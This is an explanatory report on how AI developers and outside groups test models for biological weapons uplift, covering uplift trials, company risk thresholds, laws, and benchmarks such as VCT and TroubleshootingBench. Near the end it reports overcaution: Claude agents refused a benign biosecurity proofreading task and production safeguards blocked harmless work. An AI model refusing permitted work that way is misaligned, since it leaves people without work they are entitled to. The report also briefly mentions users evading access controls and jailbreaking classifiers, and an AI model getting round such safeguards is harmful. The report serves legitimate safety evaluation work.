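# How AI developers test their models for biological risk and work with biology laboratories

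## What developers test for and how the practice began

Companies that build large AI models test them for the help they could give someone trying to cause harm with biology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run such tests before major releases and publish part of the results. Both also work with outside biologists, partly to look for dangers and partly to find out how well the models do in ordinary research. The practice took shape in 2023. By July 2025 every safety framework that a leading AI company had published mentioned biological risk, according to a review in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots.)

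### The worry

A model that helps biologists may also help someone who means harm, because both need largely the same abilities from it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gives reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments as examples. These abilities speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, but they could also help a person with little training recreate a known biological threat.

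Someone with a correct protocol can still fail in the laboratory, because the work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and rarely write down, such as judging the timing of a reaction by eye. Terrorists have seldom tried biological weapons and have mostly failed with them. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, of which 36 were biological, with a median death toll of zero.

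Developers run all of these tests to find out whether AI weakens that barrier. Unlike a website, a good model can help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. Anthropic expects that sufficiently advanced models may also supply some of the know-how that nobody has written down. OpenAI considers physical access to laboratories and materials a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70 percent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Anthropic had just disclosed five potential cases in which people used its models in ways that could support weapons development. The company took these cases as a sign that state actors doing dual-use research were evading its access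 controls, rather than as a sign that Claude was bringing an attack closer.

### Uplift and how to measure it

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Those resources usually include the internet, since a model that only repeats information people can find online gives them no uplift. An uplift trial therefore randomly assigns people either to a control group that searches the web or to a group that also uses the model.

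If p₀ is the share of the control group that succeeds and p₁ is the share of the group with the model that succeeds, two natural ways to express the result are the ratio, p₁ / p₀, and the difference, p₁ − p₀. In an invented example, 5 of 50 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 of 50 with the internet and a model. The rates are 10 and 30 percent, so the ratio is 3 and the difference is 20 percentage points. If the rates were 1 and 3 percent, the ratio would still be 3, but the difference would be only 2 points. If a thousand people made the attempt, the model would add 200 successes in the first case and 20 in the second. The ratio is also unstable when hardly anyone in the control group succeeds, and undefined when nobody does.

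In many studies, participants write plans or answers that experts grade, so there is no success rate to report. Researchers instead measure uplift as the difference between average scores. This difference is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much one extra point on a ten-point scale changes the odds of any real-world outcome.

The risk also depends on who receives the help. Novice uplift is help to people with little or no training, which could increase the number of people able to attempt something dangerous. Expert uplift is help to people who already have the skills, which could extend what the most capable of them can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the record of a roundtable with over 50 specialists, calls these concerns lowering barriers and raising the ceiling. Participants connected the first mainly with general-purpose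 chatbots and the second with specialised biological design tools. The two require different tests because a model could help a beginner substantially without being useful to a virologist.

The most direct evidence on novices comes from a wet lab, where people handle biological samples instead of working on a computer. The Los Alamos pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates uplift in knowledge from uplift in what an unskilled person can do in the lab. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need skills similar to those of a dangerous task. Every conclusion from such a trial therefore depends partly on how closely the proxy task resembles the dangerous one.

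Safeguards also complicate measurement, because a released model refuses many dangerous requests and its test results reflect those refusals as well as its ability. To measure ability alone, developers use a railfree model, a test version without safeguards, which some companies call helpful-only. Even then, a capable model may score low if the testers' elicitation is weak. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. Developers report some or all of the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release.

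### From threat model to safeguards

Testing is one step in a series of decisions that starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, what they would attempt and where an AI model could help them. From the threat model, a company derives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Companies word these thresholds differently, and much depends on the wording. The company then tests the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the main methods as automated assessments, red-teaming (experts probing for harm the model could help with) and uplift trials. Next, people inside the company judge whether the results put the model over the threshold. If the results do, or if nobody can rule it out, the company adds safeguards, which may include a classifier that blocks dangerous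 exchanges, access for vetted users only, or a decision not to release the model.

Zhang describes the published policies as nested if-then commitments and criticizes developers for often leaving implicit who might misuse the model. This omission matters because a careful trial with novices does not show what a trained team could do with the same model. Readers who do not know which group a company had in mind cannot tell whether a result that suggests low risk should reassure them.

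### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023), an early account of this kind of work, describes a six-month project in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing a Claude model through a private interface without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level information, though infrequently in most areas, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone. It called this effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" and expected the risk to become real within two to three years.

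The project relied on expert opinion and had no control group. Anthropic kept the detailed findings private for security reasons, so outsiders could not check them. Its list of next steps included measuring the speed-up compared with a search engine. Controlled trials have since replaced this sort of judgement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with extra safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific background. That roughly matches the forecast's timing, although failing to rule out a danger is a weaker finding than showing that it exists.

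RAND, an American policy research institute, ran a controlled experiment in the summer of 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Mouton and colleagues formed twelve main teams of three, each with research experience, and had them play malicious groups planning an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks and at most 80 hours per person. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, graded the written plans on a nine-point scale. The final score was the geometric mean of biological and operational feasibility, so a plan that was strong on one measure but very weak on the other scored low.

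Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point gap had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the range that the graders called satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan such an attack.

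That conclusion is based on very few teams. The reported t-value of −0.49 implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are also consistent with a true gain of up to roughly 0.8 points. Differences between the teams seem to have affected the scores more than access to a model did. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to web searches, so the experiment partly measured its safeguards rather than its capabilities. The study also covered only planning, not laboratory work.

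Newer models have made this result outdated. In later trials of similar design, participants using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than an internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. RAND itself later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which takes the opposite view.

OpenAI published its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each participant worked alone on five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders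 scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which had been written with GPT-4's help.

With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among the experts and 0.41 among the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI described them as "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI had also chosen a score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern. On nearly every task, more people reached that threshold with the model than without it, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

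The larger gain among experts is not evidence that expertise made GPT-4 more useful, because the experts used a research version that answered risky questions without refusing, while the students used ordinary GPT-4. OpenAI also noted that with 100 people only very large effects would have been detectable, and that GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and since the later trials with Claude 4 models, its "mild uplift" is a historical baseline.

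In March, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either the RAND or the OpenAI study as conclusive. Both studies still influenced the debate after newer models had come out. At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in June 2025, one participant said that the research then informing policy dated from 2024 and used models created in 2022.

### Why companies test their own models, and what the law requires

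The most obvious reason developers test their own models is that only they have access before release. Only they can make a version without guardrails or test the model during training, as OpenAI does. Mouton and colleagues also noted that governments had trouble judging the threat because the companies had much of the specialised knowledge needed to assess it. An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the company is evaluating a product it wants to sell.

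At first, companies tested their models mostly to meet voluntary commitments. In July 2023 several of them pledged at the White House to carry out internal and external security testing, with biosecurity among the named risks. According to a summary by Mouton and colleagues, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most advanced systems to test for help with biological and nuclear weapons and to report the findings to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, voluntary pledges at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul had made published safety policies a norm among large developers.

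Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has explicitly required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act addresses biological risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code calls for providers to always assess four risks, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

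California's SB 53, adopted on 29 September 2025, is less direct. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they assess their models for catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must summarise those assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, which they can do in a system card. They may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they may not make materially misleading statements about the risk. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

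So California holds a company to its own test plan. The law does not specify what standards the plan must meet, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed, so a developer could comply by following a thin plan. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that companies hold much of the expertise. Their defense depends on government bodies checking what the companies tell them.

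New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and added a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirements to hire an auditor and to have a framework do not take effect until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

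No federal statute in the United States requires developers to run these tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows events through June 2026, lists a national law as a goal of the government and finds that the only state bills to pass were modest ones that asked for little beyond what the industry already did. In September 2026, federal review of new models still relied on voluntary consultations between companies and officials.

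## The risk thresholds that the tests inform

No American law sets the level of biological ability at which an AI model needs extra protection, so each company chooses its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. Google DeepMind has a single "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quoted as current in July 2026.

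| Threshold | Whose ability rises | Compared with what | For what harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | No baseline in the policy | Making or obtaining, and then using, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | A novel weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more |
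| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working without people | No baseline in the wording | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full engineering or synthesis work |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No baseline in the wording | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in the company's reference scenarios |

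CB-1 and High describe nearly the same situation. Google DeepMind's level is probably comparable, but it describes the actor by resources and not by training, so it is unclear whether it covers a well-funded beginner or a virologist with little money. CB-2 is the most exact of the five because Anthropic defines its terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team is, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and the "small number" of specialists the model would replace means hundreds of people.

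A company that compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative rise in risk. If each model makes a beginner 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the model before it, every comparison shows the same modest gain, but after four generations the chance of success has risen about fivefold. Using a fixed baseline year, such as 2021, avoids this problem. However, that baseline is hard to reproduce in a trial, because a control group searching the web today will find AI-written answers that did not exist in 2021.

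### What would show that a model "significantly helps"?

To test whether a model has reached CB-1, a company has to decide what it means to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. "Significantly" cannot mean statistically significant, because statistical significance depends on the size of the trial. If 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. If 1 of 10 succeed without it and 3 of 10 with it, the success rate has also tripled, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 10,000 people in each group, a rise from 10 to 11 percent would pass the usual statistical test, though few people would call that significant help.

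So the company has to choose how large an effect counts. Anthropic has done this in some of its trials. Anterola and colleagues describe one in which the cutoff, set in advance, was twice the control group's score, and participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group. The policy's wording gives no reason to choose 2 rather than 1.5 or 5. The trial was also small, and its result was reported without a confidence interval, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may not be meaningful.

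The other difficulty is that a proxy task can stand in for only part of CB-1, which covers both making or obtaining a weapon and using it. Beginners who do far better on the proxy task with the model might still fail at some other step. If the trial finds no improvement, it may have been too small, the elicitation may have been too weak, or the task may have been badly chosen.

The best evidence that a model had crossed the threshold would be a large trial in which people with science degrees, using a model without guardrails, completed harmless equivalents of the hardest steps several times as often as a control group. The best evidence that it had not would be the same trial with the upper end of the result's confidence interval below a limit set in advance. Either conclusion requires a numerical cutoff and a list of tasks. The policy includes neither, so two careful companies could run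 identical trials and report opposite conclusions.

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1. CB-2 then covered models that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this definition already covered many models, because they made such people more productive. The company instead tested for something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, measured against the tools of 2023, and said it would probably revise the wording.

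On 26 May Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with a stricter requirement, that a model can stand in for scarce specialists. It also lowered the level of harm required, from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse. In June Anthropic judged that its new model, Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, but also thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the April wording, that second judgement would have been close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold, depending on how much damage those actors could do. The revision was more likely an honest correction than a way to avoid crossing the threshold, because Anthropic had explained the problem and its intention two months earlier. A sceptic could still argue that Anthropic raised the ability requirement just before a model met it, and outsiders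 had no say in the change.

### From safety levels to risk reports

Doubts like these were one reason Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. The first version, from September 2023, matched each level of ability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. ASL-3, the level that mattered most for biology, addressed models that could give people with fairly modest resources and expertise help with chemical and biological weapons. It combined a standard for preventing misuse with one for preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account by the governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment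 "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient protection.

This system required a yes-or-no answer, so Anthropic's staff treated each test as a way to "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. In October 2024 the company had already stopped specifying the tests in the policy itself, because its best tests changed too often, and had begun to require an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. When it could not make that argument for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards.

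Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was what it called a "zone of ambiguity", with biology as the example. Its models passed most of the tests staff could run quickly, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large wet-lab trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards Anthropic had outlined for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone.

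Under the new policy, Anthropic must still state whether a model has crossed a threshold, but less depends on the answer. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, which estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and assesses whether the benefits justify it. When a much more capable model comes out between reports, Anthropic explains how the model changes the report's analysis, usually in the system card. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

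The new format fits the evidence better because a company can say when a result is ambiguous, but it also makes Anthropic harder to hold to account. Under the old policy, outsiders could ask whether the safeguards for a given level were in place and, if not, whether the company had paused. Anthropic now promises to delay work only for models that could automate AI research, and only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong protections. It can still choose to pause in other cases. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself require the company to seek an outside review of its Risk Report, although the Trust can ask for one.

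### What crossing a threshold triggers

For CB-1, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. Its classifiers run in real time, and vetted users can get exemptions from them. The company keeps looking for ways people get around the classifiers, partly by paying outsiders who report weaknesses. Anthropic laid out this design in October 2024 as a series of layers, so that slower, more thorough monitoring could catch what the first filter missed.

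The remaining protections concern the weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters, so Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access to them and to grant it only briefly. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised, from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop. It reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a widely shared trick for defeating the filters than from theft.

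For CB-2, its most dangerous biological threshold, Anthropic commits to less than it believes would keep the risk low. Its policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic itself would extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and advise governments on detecting the threats that worry it most. Its industry recommendation is tougher. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or misuse stolen weights, which would probably require security near the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this recommendation on its own.

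OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two risk levels. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The Critical rule makes sense for a model whose weights would be dangerous if stolen, even before release.

A threshold may now decide which version of a model people can use, rather than whether the model is released. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

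### How other developers draw the line

The threshold in Amazon's February 2025 framework resembles CB-1 and High. A model would reach it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that provided "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research and tools, and that would let someone without specialist knowledge reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon. Meta's framework, published the same month, started from catastrophic outcomes. Meta would classify a model as high risk, and not release it, if it gave significant uplift towards such an outcome but not enough to bring it about. If a model would uniquely enable the outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. A model that only matched a rival's would arguably never meet the "uniquely" condition.

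xAI took another route in August 2025, with a number that anyone could understand: its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This is far easier to check than "significantly help", but it measures whether the safeguards work, not what the model could do without them. A highly capable model that refused reliably would pass.

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can deploy a green model with routine monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and developers should suspend deployment or development of a red one. The yellow zone is useful because it lets developers act on a model that is approaching a dangerous threshold before they can prove that it has crossed it. Anthropic acted similarly when it applied ASL-3 as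 a precaution.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Several companies measured their risk against competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. The scores cover what the policies contained before Anthropic's rewrite, and a company may do more or less in practice than it has written down. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall is not due to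 missing science.

### The proposal for a common floor

Anterola and colleagues want to replace this patchwork with a shared minimum, which companies could exceed but not undercut, and a shared way of measuring it. They argue that when outsiders cannot compare thresholds, a company with weak ones can claim to be as careful as its rivals, and the rivals then feel pressure to weaken their own.

For biology and cyberattacks, their common unit is expected harm per year, calculated as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm if it does. The AI's contribution is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. They then multiply by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's servers, is lower for vetted users, and can be higher for a model whose weights anyone can download.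 The same model can therefore fall below the floor under one kind of release and above it under another, whereas CB-1 and High do not distinguish between kinds of release.

The method gives illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down in biology. There are almost no attempts to count, no one has observed how often a sophisticated attack succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. In a hypothetical case with ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, an expert who thinks a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 would estimate one additional expected death a year. An expert who thinks it raises the chance to 1 in 1,000 would estimate 99. There are no past attacks that could show which expert is right. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose no number for biology and use their method to identify the missing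 evidence, above all a standard trial that different companies could repeat.

A strong example of how companies' written thresholds differ comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 crossed the company's cyber threshold and triggered safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack but triggered none, because Anthropic had no such threshold. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and noted that its policy had not required this, so the missing threshold does not show that Anthropic was less careful.

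There is a decent case for letting companies set different thresholds, at least for now, because they release models in different ways and face different misusers. Separate thresholds are also easier to correct. One company was able to fix CB-2's faulty wording in under two months, whereas a dozen would have had to negotiate the change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue for flexible rules because the field changes so quickly. But a company can loosen a threshold as easily as it can fix one, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

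Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. A common numerical threshold for biological risk would be premature, because it would rest on guesses. But developers could agree, without any new science, on the baseline year, the kind of person to recruit for trials and the size of effect that counts as significant. Outsiders could then compare different companies' trials.

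## Automated tests of biological knowledge and skill

Automated tests are the cheapest way for a company to gather evidence about whether a model has reached its thresholds, because they require no volunteers or laboratory. A computer gives every new model the same tasks and marks most of the answers. Developers call a set of tasks and its scoring rule a benchmark. The simplest benchmarks are exams. Harder ones ask the model to diagnose a failed experiment, make predictions from data, or complete a long computer task by itself.

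### Questions and failed experiments

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is an exam with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. A model's score is the share it gets right. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of textbook science, some of it hazardous. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) thought that many of the questions read like a science quiz. They suspected that WMDP's makers intended it for another purpose, research on getting models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

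FutureHouse, an organisation that wants to automate science, released LAB-Bench in July 2024. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) states that most science tests measured knowledge, and it presents 2,457 questions meant to test research tasks instead. For the part called ProtocolQA, the question writers put a mistake into a published laboratory protocol, and the model has to find it. OpenAI turned 108 of these questions into a harder version without answer options, in which the model reads what went wrong and explains how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg doubted that planted errors resemble real ones and pointed out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

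OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench avoids the second problem. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then made up realistic mistakes and described the failures that would follow. The set has 52 procedures with three questions each, and since none of them is online, a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. A high score is decent evidence that a model can advise someone whose experiment has failed, as long as that person can describe the failure as well as these scientists did, which a beginner might not be able to do.

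OpenAI reported both tests and four others in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further on life science and offers only to approved organisations. GPT-5.5 Pro runs with roughly ten times the computing budget.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Fix an error planted in a published protocol | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
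| TroubleshootingBench | Fix a realistic error in an unpublished procedure | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on specialist know-how | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Select the causes of a failure and the fixes for it | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Protein binding | Pick out the protein that works from five similar ones | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
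| DNA design | Beat a free design program | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

Most of these figures are the share of questions a model gets right in a single attempt. For the biorisk questions, OpenAI takes the model's consensus answer over 32 attempts, and for protein binding it allows four attempts.

The additional training raised the score on unpublished procedures by nine points and made no visible difference on published ones. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so a score near 37 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and a real improvement could easily go undetected. OpenAI writes that the specialised model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except the virology one, but its figures also show the model slightly behind on ProtocolQA and DNA design, by margins too small to be meaningful.

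### The Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) substantially more informative about real-world risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio explained in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it needed a way to measure AI help with a practical science, where success often depends on experience and hard-to-find know-how. The questions describe problems with complicated virology procedures, often with images. The question writers chose problems that matter in practice and tried to avoid any with answers that people could find online.

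Virologists then took the test to set an expert baseline. They answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, and averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 percent. It outscored 94 percent of the virologists when compared with each on the questions that person had answered, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

Scores have since risen by about 17 points. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found that OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61 percent, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored near the top. SecureBio now gives the expert baseline as 21.6 percent.

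A score nearly three times the experts' does not mean the model is three times as skilled in virology, because the scoring magnifies small differences in skill. In the multiple-response format, SecureBio requires the model to select all the correct answers. Suppose a question has five statements and a test-taker must judge all five correctly to get credit. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74 percent of the time would get credit for 0.74⁵, or about 22 percent of questions. Someone who is right 91 percent of the time would get credit for about 62 percent. In this hypothetical example, a 17-point difference in accuracy on individual statements produces a 40-point difference in the final score. A 17-point difference is still a large advantage, but it is less striking than a nearly threefold difference in scores.

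The baseline also comes from people working alone, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask colleagues. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has funded SecureBio to test groups of experts working together. Groups may well score higher than 22 percent, which would narrow the models' lead.

Models can also exploit shortcuts, which are clues in the wording or format that reveal an answer to someone who lacks the knowledge. SecureBio therefore wrote a second version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on this version too. If shortcuts had produced much of the original score, the score would probably have dropped, unless the new questions are easier in some other way.

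### What refusal-corrected scores leave out

SecureBio's figures are refusal-corrected, meaning they exclude questions the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly, its refusal-corrected score is 36/60, or 60 percent, although a user who asked all 100 questions would get 36 correct answers.

The corrected figure is better for judging whether a model has reached a threshold, because thresholds concern what a model could do without safeguards. The correction can mislead if the refused questions are unusually hard or easy, because the remaining questions are then unrepresentative. This does not seem to have mattered much here. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, and the four whose VCT scores it plotted all scored between about 59 and 62 percent.

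The corrected score is weak evidence of how much help the public can get from a model. SecureBio warns that the figures do not describe the help available to users under production safeguards, which blocked every request on one of its tests. These safeguards can also block harmless work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes how Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, asked a group of Claude agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused, and he finished the proofreading himself.

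### Prediction and design

A model that answers questions well might only be repeating what people already know, but CB-2 and Critical concern novel threats. OpenAI therefore also tests whether models can find something new in biological data.

In OpenAI's protein-binding test, the model receives five similar candidate proteins, their predicted 3D structures, a computer and a browser. Specialised software rates all five as likely to attach to a target. OpenAI knows from laboratory results that only one does, but it doesn't tell the model how many to look for. A model that picked correctly would therefore improve on the best design software. OpenAI set 50 percent as its level of concern, and no model in the June card scored above 3.1 percent.

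These scores are oddly low. Someone who always named one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time, and at least once in four attempts 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). So if OpenAI counts four attempts in the usual way, where one success is enough, a person with no knowledge of biology could exceed the level of concern. The models probably did worse than chance because they named several proteins or none. In that case, the test partly measures how many working proteins a model expects to find, and a score near zero is less reassuring than it looks.

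In the DNA design test, the model rewrites random DNA so that well-known regulatory proteins will attach to it, and other software estimates how well each design works. OpenAI would consider the ability significant if the model beat a simple, free program 80 percent of the time. The best of the three models beat it 16.5 percent of the time, so the free program would have been the better tool for someone with bad intentions who wanted this ability.

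OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, replaces both tasks with four others on biological data, including predictions of how proteins function.

OpenAI added more tests in November with its general-purpose GPT-6.2 models, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of them. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished, the model has to predict them rather than recall them. Someone who can predict which ideas will work wastes fewer experiments, which would help both vaccine developers and weapons programmes.

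Bio-Probe's weakness is its small size. If a model rated the correct outcome more likely on 14 of the 21 hypotheses, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 83 percent, a range that includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. Scoring the probabilities themselves makes better use of so few cases. One common method sets the penalty as the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a 90 percent forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a 50 percent forecast always gets 0.25. Even so, results from seven people's laboratories can't represent biology as a whole.

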